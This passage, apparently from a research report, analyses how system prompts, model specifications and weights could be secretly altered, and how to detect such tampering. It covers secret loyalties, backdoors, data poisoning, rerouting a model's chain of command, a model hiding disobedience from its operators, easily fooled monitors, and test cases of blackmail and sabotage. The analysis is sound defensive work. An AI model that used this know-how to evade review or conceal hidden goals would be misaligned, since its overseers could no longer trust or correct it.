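The company can sign the parts that stay the same, which are the template and the program that fills it in. For each request, the server then logs the template's version, the inserted values and the hash of the finished prompt. An auditor can later fill in the approved template with the same values and check that

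H(R(T, v)) = h,

where T is the signed template, v the logged values, R the approved program, H the hash function and h the logged hash. If the two sides differ, then the server used a different template or program, or part of the log is wrong.

The calculation has to be exactly repeatable. If the program puts a list of tools in random order or reads the current time without logging it, authorised prompts will fail the check. Developers can avoid this by fixing the order and recording the time as one of the values.

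A match shows that the server assembled the prompt correctly, but the inserted values may still contain malicious instructions. Suppose the account type comes from a field that customers can edit, and a customer enters an instruction to reveal other people's balances. The auditor would insert the same instruction and get the same hash. The program should therefore accept only the bank's account types in that field, and only a valid date in the date field.

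Some inserted values, such as search results, notes from earlier conversations or a project's instruction file, can't be restricted in this way because they can contain almost anything. The developer can place most of this material outside the system prompt, where the model should give it less authority, and log where each piece came from. Instruction files are harder to handle because the model is supposed to obey them, so they need separate approval.

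Logging the hash and the inserted values also saves space. If the finished prompt is 20 kilobytes, storing it in full for ten million conversations a day would take 200 gigabytes, while storing a 300-byte record for each would take 3 gigabytes. The company can keep the full text whenever the live check fails, since that is when an investigator will need it.

The server has to record the text after the last program that can alter it has run, or the log will miss any instruction that a chat template adds. These logs may contain personal information, so the company should limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.

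Such a log would have helped with a later dispute about Grok. Grok cast doubt on the accepted estimate that six million Jews died in the Holocaust, and *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports that xAI attributed the answer to the unauthorised change in May. A record of the exact prompt behind that answer would show whether it still contained the unauthorised text. The record could not prove that the text caused the answer, but xAI could test that by asking the same question many times with and without the text.

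### What does a published prompt prove?

Publishing a prompt lets outsiders read the instructions and object to them. It also makes it harder for a company to approve an embarrassing change without outsiders noticing. But posting a prompt on GitHub doesn't prove that the company's servers use the same text. If an employee edits only the live prompt, the published copy won't show the change, and readers who check it will be wrongly reassured.

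Asking the chatbot to recite its system prompt is an unreliable check. The model may get the text wrong or leave parts out, and an attacker can write a prompt that instructs it to recite the published version. An answer that matches the published text is therefore weak evidence that the prompt is unchanged, though an unexpected instruction in the answer is a good reason to investigate.

Attestation could show whether a server is using the published prompt template. The server's hardware would sign a report covering the weights, the template and the program that assembles the prompt. An outside checker could then compare the template's hash in the report with the hash of the published copy. If xAI had used attestation, and the report had covered the prompt that was actually loaded, this check would have exposed a change to Grok's template. The values inserted into the template would still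 need to be logged, and the checker would still have to trust the hardware.

Without the company's cooperation, an outsider can check whether a service is running under its published system prompt only by testing its answers. This is related to membership inference, a group of methods for finding out whether a particular sample contributed to a model's performance. *Membership Inference Attacks Against In-Context Learning* (2024) notes that these methods can help auditors trace data, but that working from a model's final outputs alone may be hard with text.

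The auditor could adapt the model equality test described earlier by running the trusted copy of the model with the published prompt. The null hypothesis would then be that the deployed system uses the same prompt, model and settings as the trusted copy.

Suppose that under the published prompt the model mentions a politician in 60% of its answers to one question, and a secret edit has cut this to 5%. In 20 answers, the auditor would expect about 12 mentions from the trusted copy and one from the service. If the service were using the published prompt, the chance of getting one mention or none would be about three in ten million.

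That works because the auditor happened to ask the right question. An auditor who doesn't know what the edit concerns might try 1,000 questions with 20 answers to each, for a total of 20,000 requests. At a 5% false-alarm rate per question, about 50 questions would look suspicious by chance. Dividing the threshold by the number of questions lowers it to 0.005%. The result for the politician would still easily be significant at that level, but a smaller effect might not be.

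Ordinary prompts can leave a measurable trace, as Mei and colleagues found with the provider that adds its own instructions to every request. A line in a prompt that affected only one subject would be much harder to detect, and one that did nothing until a trigger appeared would usually be missed.

For a closed model, the auditor could send the published prompt through the developer's API and use the responses as the reference, provided the developer doesn't add hidden instructions there too. Something other than the prompt could still cause a difference from the reference, so the auditor would need the company's records to find out whether anyone had changed the prompt.

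## What would tampering with a model specification do, and how could it be detected?

A hostile edit to a system prompt takes effect in the next conversation, but one to a model specification affects nobody until the company trains a model with the altered text. By then, the attacker may have restored the original. To work out what the edit did, an investigator has to know which parts of training used the specification.

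### From the document to the model

A specification affects a model partly through staff, who can use it when they write example answers, design tests or decide which behaviour to fix next. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the Model Spec is written mainly for human readers and describes the behaviour OpenAI wants without prescribing how the company trains for it.

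Developers also put the specification into the prompts of models that write or grade training data. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic has used since 2023, a model criticises and rewrites its own draft answers according to written principles. In the next stage, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model compares pairs of answers using the same principles.

Anthropic published a new constitution on 21 January 2026, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (2026). It has a larger role in training than the old one. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses the constitution to write documents that explain it, conversations where it is relevant, answers that fit it, and rankings of possible answers, all of which can be used to train later models.

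*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes one such process, which produces conversations where a user asks for advice about an ethical problem. A program splits the constitution into sections and uses them to generate problems. Claude drafts an answer, then receives the relevant section and rewrites the answer to fit it as closely as possible. Altering a section could affect both the problems and the final answers.

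Anthropic also trains models directly on documents about the constitution that look like ordinary web pages or stories rather than conversations. Kutasov and colleagues found that such documents taught models the constitution's contents better than the same information in question-and-answer form.

OpenAI trains its reasoning models with a published method called deliberative alignment. A model with the written rules in its prompt produces example answers, along with the reasoning that leads from the rules to each answer. OpenAI then removes the rules from the prompts and trains a new model on the examples, so that it learns to recall the rules without having them in its prompt. In a later stage, a grader with access to the rules scores the new model's answers. OpenAI cautions that this is not a complete solution and that different behaviours need different training methods, so some clauses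 of its Model Spec may affect training much less than others.

One altered specification could corrupt the examples, the grades and the explanatory texts. If the grader in the company's final tests reads the same altered copy, it will also mark the altered behaviour as correct.

### One altered clause

Suppose a specification tells the assistant to report serious criticisms of a company's safety record and explain how strong the evidence is. Someone then limits this to criticisms "that a court or regulator has confirmed". The new wording sounds responsible, but it would help any company whose problems only journalists or former employees have reported so far.

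A model that generates training questions from this clause would still produce questions about companies' safety records. The model that rewrites the answers would remove well-supported but unconfirmed criticisms, and the grader would then give higher scores to answers without them.

If the clause governs 0.5% of 200,000 graded comparisons, it affects 1,000 of them. A reviewer who reads 500 comparisons chosen at random has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.995^500) of seeing at least one affected comparison, and will see 2.5 on average.

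The reviewer also has to recognise the error. If they do so with probability r each time, their chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.005r)^500.

The chance falls to about 53% with r = 0.3 and about 22% with r = 0.1. A low r is realistic here because the preferred answer may be accurate, polite and well written. Only someone who remembers the original clause, or has it open, would notice what is missing.

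Ordinary disagreement also makes the altered comparisons hard to notice. When OpenAI compared the public's preferences with the rankings of a model applying its Model Spec, people agreed with the model about 80% of the time. They were giving their own views, not checking whether the model had applied the text correctly. But if a reviewer agreed with a grader at the same rate, 500 comparisons would produce about 100 disagreements, and the two or three caused by tampering would be hard to pick out.

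A better review would sort the comparisons by clause and show each one beside the approved wording. In a specification with 200 equally weighted clauses, reading three comparisons per clause takes 600 readings. With r = 0.3, the chance of catching the altered clause rises to about 66%. A reviewer who becomes suspicious can read more comparisons for that clause.

Some changes to training data may be impossible to detect by reading it. Banerjee and Aarne cite Phantom Transfer, a data poisoning attack in which an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned samples even after being told exactly how the attack worked. *Secretly Loyal AIs* raises the related problem of subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through training data that has nothing to do with the trait. If a company used a model trained on the altered clause to write training data for its successor, restoring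 the original specification might not remove the clause's effect. So far, though, the traits passed on this way have been simple, such as a favourite animal.

*Secretly Loyal AIs* also discusses hiding a trigger for loyal behaviour in the specification. This is much harder than rewording a clause because, as with a hidden clause in a system prompt, the attacker would probably first have to fine-tune a model to recognise the trigger.

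### Experiments with changed documents

Much of the trained model's conduct depends on the rewriting step in Anthropic's process. When Kutasov and colleagues left it out, the model took harmful actions in 19% of fictional tests, compared with about 1% when they included it. The tests gave the model an opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. This experiment removed the rewrite rather than carrying it out with an altered text, but an attacker who controlled the text used in this step might have considerable influence over the model.

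In a separate experiment, training a model on a large set of documents about the constitution, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Most of the stories were not about blackmail, so the model applied what it learned to situations it had not seen. In tests on smaller models, the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour. Because that training encouraged the same behaviour as the documents, the tests don't show whether the documents' influence would survive training that encouraged the opposite.

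Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested that case in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a shipping business in which an AI chooses crews for trading voyages, and wrote two sets of documents about it. In one set, AI dispatchers share work fairly among qualified crews, as a charter requires, while in the other they choose the cheapest crew. They trained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens of one set or the other.

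Both copies then received the same 8,192 examples of correct choices. In every example, the fairest crew was also the cheapest, so the examples did not show which motive was right. In tests on voyages where the two motives led to different crews, the model with the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the model with the profit documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

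Of these experiments, this one is closest to a specification swap, because only the documents differed while the examples stayed the same. It shows that changing a text can determine what a model does when the rest of its training is consistent with more than one behavior.

The documents had much less influence once a small share of the examples contradicted them. Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with ones in which the assistant chose profit over the charter. The model trained on the charter documents then followed the charter only 13% of the time. After the reverse change, the profit-seeking model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time instead of 92%.

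| Change to training | Behaviour measured | Without the change | With the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues left out the final rewrite | Harmful actions in fictional tests | 1% | 19% |
| Kutasov and colleagues added constitution documents and stories | Blackmail in a fictional test | 65% | 19% |
| Baines and colleagues made 2% of examples favour profit | Following the charter | 90% | 13% |
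| Baines and colleagues added charter documents (GLM-4.5-Air) | Following two rules that the examples never demonstrated | 19% | 53% |
| Baines and colleagues added charter documents (Gemma 3 27B) | Following the same two rules | 26% | 37% |

These results suggest that an attacker would affect the model more by changing the text used to produce the examples and grades than by changing the text used to produce the explanatory documents. If unaltered examples contradicted the altered documents, the model would probably follow the examples. Editing a master copy used at every stage would avoid that conflict.

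Altering 1,000 comparisons may not be enough, even though 164 examples were. Those 164 made up 2% of the examples, and the other 98% gave the model no reason to choose either motive. In a real training run, clauses about honesty might also apply to questions about a company's safety record and move the model back towards full answers. Baines and colleagues tested one mixture of conflicting examples, with 10% favouring each motive, and found that both motives weakened. They also trained only once for most conditions, and their shipping task is far simpler than a chat assistant's work.

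The effect of the charter documents also depends on the training method. With another model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, the documents raised charter-following by 34% when the researchers trained on worked examples, but by only 8% when they used a form of reinforcement learning in which the model did not reason before answering. According to Baines and colleagues, Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI found that the effects of such documents tend to disappear during training for reasoning, while Li and colleagues found that documents about a model specification can shape what a model learns from later examples.

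In all of these experiments, the researchers changed the training material openly. No experiment tested a covert, malicious edit that had to get past a developer's reviewers, graders and safety tests. The claim that someone could subvert a frontier model by tampering with its specification is therefore an inference from how these documents work in training. The inference is reasonable for a broad change in conduct, but it has much weaker support for a secret loyalty, which the model would also have to conceal.

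### Redirecting the chain of command

Some specifications also rank the sources of a model's instructions. In OpenAI's chain of command, each rule and instruction has an authority level, and when two conflict, the model should follow the one with the higher level. For example, a developer can change many of the model's defaults but can't override its hard safety rules.

An attacker could try to exploit this ranking instead of teaching the model a new goal. The model has already learned to obey whatever has the highest authority, so a small change to the text about authority might change much of its behaviour. In a more ambitious version, the attacker leaves every document unchanged and uses further training to change which instructions the model treats as authoritative. Comparing the specification with its approved copy would not detect this change, because it would be in the weights.

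Tampering with a model specification could work, according to one argument, because models have to adapt to different system prompts and so must be somewhat flexible about whose instructions they follow. Redirecting an existing behavior might also take less training data than creating a new one, and a filter might not flag data about following instructions.

There are good reasons to doubt this. Safety training may have fixed the model's main priorities too firmly for a small amount of further training to change them. The way the model determines who has authority over it may also be linked to its other abilities, so changing it would make the model noticeably worse at ordinary work.

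The attacker also needs the model to hide its disobedience, because a model that openly ignored its operator's instructions would attract attention in the first round of tests. The model would have to keep track of what the operator wants, act accordingly most of the time, and serve someone else only when that was safe. It is unknown whether an attacker could deliberately train a model to do this, and the experiments on specifications described above don't address the question.

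A developer could look for such a change by giving the model different system prompts and measuring how much its behaviour varies. A model that secretly follows someone else's instructions may respond less to these prompts than earlier versions did. Reduced sensitivity can also have harmless causes, so it would be a reason to inspect the weights and training records but would not prove an attack.

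### Checking the document

Outsiders can hold some of the reference copies of a specification. OpenAI keeps a public archive of the released versions of its Model Spec, starting with the second, from 12 February 2025. Anthropic has released its constitution under terms that let anyone copy it. If thousands of people have copies of an earlier version, nobody can secretly change the record of what it said.

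The public version of a model specification doesn't show which text a training job used. OpenAI says that its Model Spec leaves out some internal policy distinctions and usually aims up to three months ahead of the models' current behaviour. Anthropic gives Claude additional guidelines on subjects such as medical advice, and some of its specialised models don't fully fit its constitution. A difference between the public text and the training text may therefore be legitimate.

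Alan Chan of GovAI, a research organisation, writes in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that a published specification is unlikely to disclose objectionable behaviour such as a secret loyalty. A company that wanted such behaviour could publish one text and train on another. Chan notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has developers submit their specifications to the EU's AI Office. A regulator with a dated copy could later ask the company to explain any difference between that copy and the text in its training records.

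Each training job should check the signature on its copy of the specification and record the copy's hash and version number. If someone altered the text for one night and restored it in the morning, that night's records would contain an unfamiliar hash, and the company would know which jobs to investigate.

If models never receive the whole document, the records should include a hash of the exact text in each prompt. Anthropic's process for writing advice, for example, gives Claude one section at a time. An attacker could change a section after a program had extracted it, and a hash of the master copy would not reveal the change. Scoring guides, translations and instructions for human graders should be hashed too, because a change in any of them can reverse a grade.

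When the approved and training copies differ, a person should read the differences. This takes much less time than rereading the specification, and the reader would see the added words about courts and regulators at once. The reader might not object to them, so the record should also include who proposed the change and why.

### Testing the graders

The company can also test the grader before it grades any training data. Staff prepare pairs of answers for each clause, decide which answer in each pair is better under the approved text, and store their decisions where the specification's editors can't change them. If the grader starts getting the pairs for one clause wrong, the text, the grader or its instructions have changed.

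Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe a similar test at OpenAI in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. They wrote hypothetical answers to each test prompt and had people label them as compliant or not. They then compared these labels with the verdicts of a grader using the prompt's scoring guide, and examined each disagreement by hand. They were looking for mistakes in the guides, but a company could repeat the test before every training job to look for tampering.

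If the altered clause reverses the grader's verdict on 30% of the test pairs about companies' safety records, the chance of seeing at least one reversal is about 83% with five pairs (1 − 0.7^5) and about 97% with ten. Testing ten pairs for each of 225 clauses would take 2,250 gradings, about 1% of the 200,000 in the example.

The two answers in each pair have to be close enough in quality that a change to the clause could change which one the grader picks. If one answer lists several well-documented criticisms and the other is rude and evasive, the grader will pick the first under either version of the clause. An attacker who knows the pairs could also word the edit to leave those choices unchanged, so the company should keep some pairs secret and replace them regularly.

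### Behaviour that doesn't match the text

After training, testers can compare the model's behaviour with the published specification. Guo and Wolfe used 596 short conversations to test 225 clauses of the Model Spec. A grading model received the Model Spec, the conversation and a short scoring guide, and scored each answer five times on a scale of 1 to 7. An answer passed if its median score was 6 or 7.

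Six OpenAI models complied with the specification between 72% and 89% of the time. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87%, failing about 77 of the 596 tests. If someone altered one clause and the model failed all three tests of it as a result, the overall score would fall by only half a percentage point.

Looking at each clause separately helps only a little when there are only three tests per clause. If the model fails 13% of tests at random, the chance that it fails all three for a given clause is 0.13³, or about 0.2%. Across 225 clauses, the chance that this happens at least once is about 39%. Real failures tend to cluster in clauses that are difficult for models to follow, which makes failing all three tests for a clause more common than this calculation suggests.

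Models from several developers fail such tests too. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against published specifications. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's constitution 84% of the time on average, and GPT-4.1 averaged 79%. Scores were lower on some important subjects, including political manipulation. Newer models may do better, but an investigator can't assume that an untampered model would have passed.

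OpenAI gives several ordinary reasons why its models depart from the Model Spec. Training may lag behind a new version of the spec, or accidentally teach something that conflicts with it. No training process can cover every situation, and a model may learn to give the right answers for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in other situations. An outside tester would find it very hard to tell any of these from sabotage.

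Vague clauses make the problem worse because reasonable people can disagree about what counts as a violation. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 questions that set the principles of a specification against each other, and found thousands of cases in which the text contradicted itself or was open to several interpretations. If one clause calls for frankness and another for caution, a model that leaves out an unconfirmed criticism may be following the second clause. An attacker could exploit this by making a clause slightly vaguer, perhaps without writing anything false.

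A rough calculation shows how little a single failure proves. Suppose that one clause in a thousand has been the target of tampering, that a tampered clause fails its test 90% of the time, and that a normal clause fails 13% of the time. After a failure, the probability of tampering is

(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.13) ≈ 0.7%.

The failure has made tampering about seven times as likely, but an ordinary training problem is still by far the better explanation.

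A change from the previous model is more informative. Suppose the last model passed 87 of 100 tests on a clause, the new one passes 40, and the approved text of the clause hasn't changed. Chance can't explain a difference that large. Investigators should then check which text the training jobs used. If the records contain an altered version, investigators could train two small models that differ only in the text, as Baines and colleagues did, and see whether the model trained on the altered version reproduces the behaviour.

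Asking the model about its rules would be a poor way to detect tampering. In the shipping experiment, the model that had abandoned the charter could still recall the charter's contents and endorsed it in conversation about as often as the model that followed it. In a related experiment, a model trained on the charter documents sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. Testers have to observe the model in situations where the original and altered clauses call for different actions.

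### Tracing the weights back to approved inputs

Even if every copy of the specification now matches the approved text, the company may want evidence that the approved text was used to train the model's current weights. That requires a record of each step from the document to the finished model. Banerjee and Aarne recommend signing checkpoints and verifying their provenance at each stage of development.

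For each batch of training data, the record would identify the specification, the prompts built from it, the model that wrote or graded the data, and the results. For each stretch of training, it would identify the starting checkpoint, the data in order, the software and its settings, and the checkpoint at the end. At 10 kilobytes each, the records for the 200,000 comparisons would take up only 2 gigabytes.

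A record made by a compromised machine can be false, so an auditor should repeat some of the work. The easiest part to repeat is the grading. The auditor gives the same grader the same pairs of answers, but with a trusted copy of the specification, and counts how many verdicts change for each clause:

change rate = (comparisons under the clause whose verdict changes) / (all comparisons under the clause).

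Suppose 5% of the grader's verdicts change when it repeats its work with the same text. Of the 1,000 comparisons governed by the altered clause, about 50 would change by chance. If 400 changed, the auditor would know to examine that clause, even without noticing anything odd in any single answer. Repeating all 200,000 comparisons at 2,000 tokens each would use 400 million tokens and cost $2,000 at an assumed price of $5 per million. This is a much stronger check than having someone read 500 comparisons, and probably cheaper, but the company must keep the old grader and the rejected answers.

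Repeating the training is more expensive. The company divides the run into segments and saves a checkpoint after each one. For segment k, the result should be

Wₖ₊₁ = F(Wₖ, Dₖ, sₖ),

where Wₖ is the saved state at the start, Dₖ the data in order, sₖ the settings and random choices, and F the training program. The auditor runs the program again from the saved state and compares the hash of the result with the recorded one. The auditor should also check that each segment starts from exactly the state in which the previous one ended. That comparison takes little computing, and it would expose someone who replaced a checkpoint between two segments.

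If the run has 100 segments and cost $10 million, repeating five of them costs about $500,000. Five segments chosen at random would have an 84% chance of including a falsified one if 30 were falsified, but only a 5% chance if one was falsified. Each saved state is also larger than the finished model, because the training program keeps extra running averages for every weight. For a model whose weights fill 400 gigabytes, a full state might take 2.4 terabytes, so 100 of them would take 240 terabytes.

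An exact match is hard to achieve because computers round numbers, so the order of a calculation can change its result. In a common number format, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. In a large training run, thousands of processors add up their results in an order that can vary between runs, and small differences grow as training continues. Engineers can force a fixed order, but that usually slows the run and may require the audit to use the same type of hardware. Accepting a close match could let small edits go undetected, as it does with compressed copies of a model.

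Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty because the model produces its own training data. The auditor needs a record of every answer and reward, or has to reproduce them exactly. If the model used live websites or other outside services, the same request may no longer return the same result. The auditor can then recompute the weight updates from the recorded answers, but has to trust the record of where those answers came from.

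Proof-of-training methods are meant for a verifier who doesn't trust the company to choose what to show. In one design, the company first gives the verifier hashes of its training data and checkpoints. The verifier then picks random segments of the training for the company to reveal and repeat. The company can't substitute data that looks better, because the hash wouldn't match. This method has the same costs and rounding problems as an internal audit, and the verifier needs access to enough hardware to repeat a segment.

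A cryptographic proof could in principle show that the company carried out the calculation correctly without revealing the data or the weights. Producing one takes far more computing than the calculation itself, so it is impractical for an entire frontier training run. Running the training on attested hardware would take less computing, but the verifier would then have to trust the hardware's keys and the software that records the inputs.

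Outsiders face a further obstacle because, as Chan points out, the details of how a company generates its training data may be too commercially sensitive to publish, though a government customer might see more than the public does. An outside auditor might have to work inside the company under a confidentiality agreement and publish only their conclusion.

Repeating the training can also miss a specification swap. If a grader used the altered clause and the company trained honestly on the resulting grades, every segment would reproduce perfectly. To detect the swap, the auditor has to repeat the grading and other data generation from the approved text. But those results would also match if the people who approve the text had already signed the altered clause.

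## Who could carry out a swap, and what restrains people with the authority to approve changes?

Any of the few people who approve changes to a specification can sign an altered clause without breaking into anything. A similarly small group usually decides which weights and prompts go live. Most other attackers start with much less access, though the amount depends on the component.

| Attacker | Weights | System prompt | Specification |
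|---|---|---|---|
| Outside intruder | Must break into the model store or release pipeline | Often easier, through a flawed database or code repository | Must break into internal documents |
| State service | Same routes with better tools, or a recruited employee | Same | Most easily through a recruited employee |
| Ordinary insider | Direct, if they train or deploy models | Direct, if they run the product | Direct, if they help to write it |
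| Senior executive | Can approve or order a release | Can approve or order an edit | Can approve or order a revision |
| Misaligned AI agent | Whatever its credentials allow | Direct, if it maintains the product's code | Direct, if it prepares training data from the text |

These are estimates of what each attacker could plausibly reach, and companies will differ.

### How likely is each attacker?

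Banerjee and Aarne rate states as the most likely to attack the integrity of an AI model. They rate insiders as moderately likely, and terrorist groups as moderately likely to try but less likely to succeed. These judgements cover every kind of integrity attack, including data poisoning. Banerjee and Aarne expect terrorists to plant crude material in public datasets, and an attacker who can only do that can't carry out a swap.

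Banerjee and Aarne see states as possible attackers because of their motive, money and past behaviour, such as Stuxnet and Triton, both malicious software aimed at industrial control systems. None of these precedents involved an AI model, and Banerjee and Aarne themselves think states are unlikely to sabotage models until AI matters more to weapons. States also risk retaliation if they are caught, and they have a limited supply of undisclosed software flaws to exploit.

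Insiders get a lower rating partly because the law deters them, but that deterrent may be weaker than it looks. US espionage law clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. However, Banerjee and Aarne know of no case that tests whether the main computer crime statute covers employees who subvert a model through access their employer gave them.

The first two categories also overlap, because a state can recruit an employee. Banerjee predicted in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* (May 2026) that several states would have covert insiders at frontier companies by the time AI systems can automate AI research.

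Banerjee and Aarne leave out financially motivated criminals because ransomware and theft pay better. This is reasonable for weights but less so for prompts, which are easier to change, as Haiou's hidden advertising showed. The known prompt changes were crude, so they are a poor guide to what a capable state would do.

Banerjee and Aarne don't rate senior executives separately, but they single them out for scrutiny. An executive can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence the people who would investigate. In a later post, Banerjee says he is most concerned about company leaders and states. He adds that leaders can get models that haven't had safety training, and that their jobs will be among the last that AI takes over.

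One historical parallel in the IAPS report is Volkswagen, whose diesel cars cut their emissions when the software detected a test. This resembles a backdoor triggered by the test. The scheme lasted for years although many people worked on the cars, which shows that a scheme can stay secret even when it needs several participants. Outside researchers exposed it by measuring emissions on the road.

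Banerjee and Aarne thought that AI models at the time probably couldn't tamper with a successor's training but might soon be able to. The evidence since then is mixed. David Rein, a tester from the evaluation organisation METR who worked inside Anthropic, found excessive permissions and easily fooled monitors, but he also found the models very bad at key steps of an attack, according to Wiblin (2026). Two months after Wiblin's recording, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

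Agents also have more access than they used to. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that the company merged. An agent with that access wouldn't need to steal a human engineer's password to change a deployment script.

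### When the official version is the compromised one

Suppose a head of research secretly trains a second copy of the company's coding model to leave flaws in one customer's software. She also chooses which checkpoint the company releases. She puts the copy through the usual tests, which don't contain the trigger for this behavior, and signs its hash. Every server then loads the compromised weights, and attestation confirms that it is running the approved model because the hash matches the one she signed.

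The legitimate checkpoint may still be in the archive, labelled as a rejected candidate. To find the attack, an investigator needs evidence other than a comparison with the reference copy, such as training records that don't reproduce the released weights or odd neurons found during an inspection. But the head of research can decide who sees the training records and can describe the release as a routine update.

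The same thing can happen with a prompt or specification, and it may take even less effort. An executive can ask an employee to make the edit and give a plausible reason for it. The employee may not know that the new clause serves a hidden purpose.

A defence against this has to limit what one person can approve, or at least make the approval visible to someone they don't control.

| Control | Who must collude to defeat it | Cost in speed |
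|---|---|---|
| Multi-party authorisation | Enough approvers to reach the required number, or one person who administers the approval system | A wait for a second reader at every change |
| Separate build and release teams | One person in each team, or a manager who can give orders to both | A handover at every release, and slower urgent fixes |
| Append-only log | The approver and everyone who holds a copy of the log | Almost none |
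| Reference hashes held outside | The insider and the custodian, unless the insider registered compromised weights as official | Seconds if the custodian only records hashes, perhaps days if it must approve them |
| The same rules for internal models | The same people as for each rule above | The highest, because researchers change these models constantly |

### Requiring several approvals

Banerjee and Aarne recommend multi-party authorisation before a model goes into production, with an independent check that the deployed model matches the authorised checkpoint. The number of people who can approve matters as much as the number of approvals required.

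Suppose 40 employees can approve releases, and each has a 1% chance of being compromised, independently of the others. If one approval is enough, there is a 33% chance (1 − 0.99^40) that at least one of them could release a swap alone. The chance that enough approvers are compromised to release a swap falls to about 6% if two approvals are required, and to about 0.7% if three are. With only eight approvers and two approvals required, it is about 0.3%. Cutting the list to eight therefore reduces the risk more than requiring a third approval, and takes less time per release.

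Requiring two people to approve a change assumes that they will judge it independently, which is doubtful. An executive who appoints both approvers, or decides their pay, may need only one accomplice, or none, to get a swap approved. At least one approver should therefore answer to someone outside the executive's chain of command, such as a committee of the board.

Honest approvers can also fail by signing whatever they receive. Pistillo and colleagues propose testing this by submitting deliberately flawed proposals and counting how many the human approvers reject. US airport security similarly projects images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray feeds. If an approver catches 14 of 20 planted swaps, they miss 30%, and two such approvers working independently would both miss about 9%. Miss rates for real swaps would probably be higher, because people are more careful when they suspect a test.

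Two copies of one AI model should count as a single party when a change requires two approvals. If someone has swapped that model's weights, both copies are compromised, and a person who proposes a change needs no human accomplice. Companies will be tempted to let an AI agent give the second approval because it takes seconds. A model from another developer would be a better second reviewer, but it might share some of the same blind spots.

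### Separate teams and lasting records

When one team builds a model and another releases it, the builders can't write to the production store and the release team can't alter a checkpoint. The release team should fetch the checkpoint and compute the hash itself. If it relies on a hash from the builders, it confirms only that it has the file they chose to send.

Banerjee and Aarne note that dividing knowledge of data filters between teams reduces productivity and concentrates power in the few people who still understand the whole system. Separating release duties would have the same drawbacks. A release team that doesn't understand the model can stop an unapproved file but will struggle to question an approved one.

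In an append-only log, where people can add entries but not change or delete them, the head of research in the example would have to put her name beside the hash and state what testing occurred and how the model should behave. The log doesn't stop a bad release, but if she later claims the release was routine, an investigator can check that claim against the training records. An executive might order an administrator to destroy the log, so the company should immediately copy each new entry to a place it doesn't control.

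### Hashes held by an outside party

The company could give each reference hash to an outside custodian, such as an auditor or regulator, when it approves the hash. A typical hash is only 32 bytes long and doesn't let the custodian recover the weights. However, someone who guesses a short prompt can confirm the guess by hashing it. The company can prevent this by adding a secret random value to the prompt before hashing.

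If an executive later swaps the weights and leaves the old hash in place, the weights on the servers no longer match it. If she registers a new hash, she creates a dated record that the model changed, and the custodian can ask which tests the company ran on the new version. The custodian won't detect weights that were compromised before their first registration, but it can stop the company from quietly changing its account of which version was official.

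The custodian also needs evidence of what the servers are running. If the company just reports a hash each week, the custodian is comparing two numbers that both came from the company. Attestation would help, as would letting an inspector hash a server's weights in person.

### Models used only inside the company

A company may run its most capable model internally for months before customers see it. Pistillo and colleagues point out that public model reports cover individual models at release, but not how a company uses agents in its own research. A swapped internal model could write the next public model's training data, grade its answers or review the code that deploys it.

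Forethought describes a severe version in which an insider puts a backdoor's password in the system prompt or codebase of an internal model. Each instance that reads the password passes it to others, and together they tamper with the development of future models. The scenario is speculative and involves AI that does nearly all AI research, but it shows why the prompts of internal agents need reference copies too.

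Applying the full release procedure to every experimental checkpoint would halt research. A practical rule would cover any internal model that can write to training data, production code or the monitoring system, and exempt isolated experiments. Even this rule would be unpopular, because every extra approval adds to a delay that Anthropic is trying to remove. The company reports that Claude sessions already spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person.

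If prevention fails, the response has to be fast. Pistillo and colleagues describe an OpenAI incident in which a monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took another 2.5 hours to stop the run.

### What developers have promised, and what outsiders have checked

Anthropic listed two-party authorisation for access to model weights among the stricter security protections it activated in May 2025. The stated purpose was mainly to prevent theft, but the rule would also obstruct someone trying to overwrite the weights if it covers write access. The same month, xAI promised to stop employees from editing Grok's prompt without review, a measure aimed directly at unauthorised changes.

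According to Pistillo and colleagues, people at frontier companies still make the major decisions about whether to train or deploy a model, including chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees. Requiring human approval restrains a misaligned agent, but some of the people who give that approval are the executives Banerjee worries about most. Requiring approval from several independent people is therefore a stronger safeguard than requiring it from one.

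Anthropic reports near-complete monitoring only for its most-used internal platform, and OpenAI says it monitors most deployment settings. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them. At that pace, human review of 5,000 flags from one incident would take 100 weeks, though a company could presumably speed up in an emergency. Anthropic also acknowledges that there are simple ways to disable monitoring.

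Outsiders have checked some of this. Apollo Research, where Pistillo works, planted failures in records of agents' work to test how often monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI missed them. No comparable test of the human reviewers is public. In the most extensive independent assessment so far, much of the decisive evidence was redacted, and a planned check of how much computing power went to safety was dropped midway. These exercises mostly concern agents and their monitors, so they provide little evidence about whether production servers run the approved weights.

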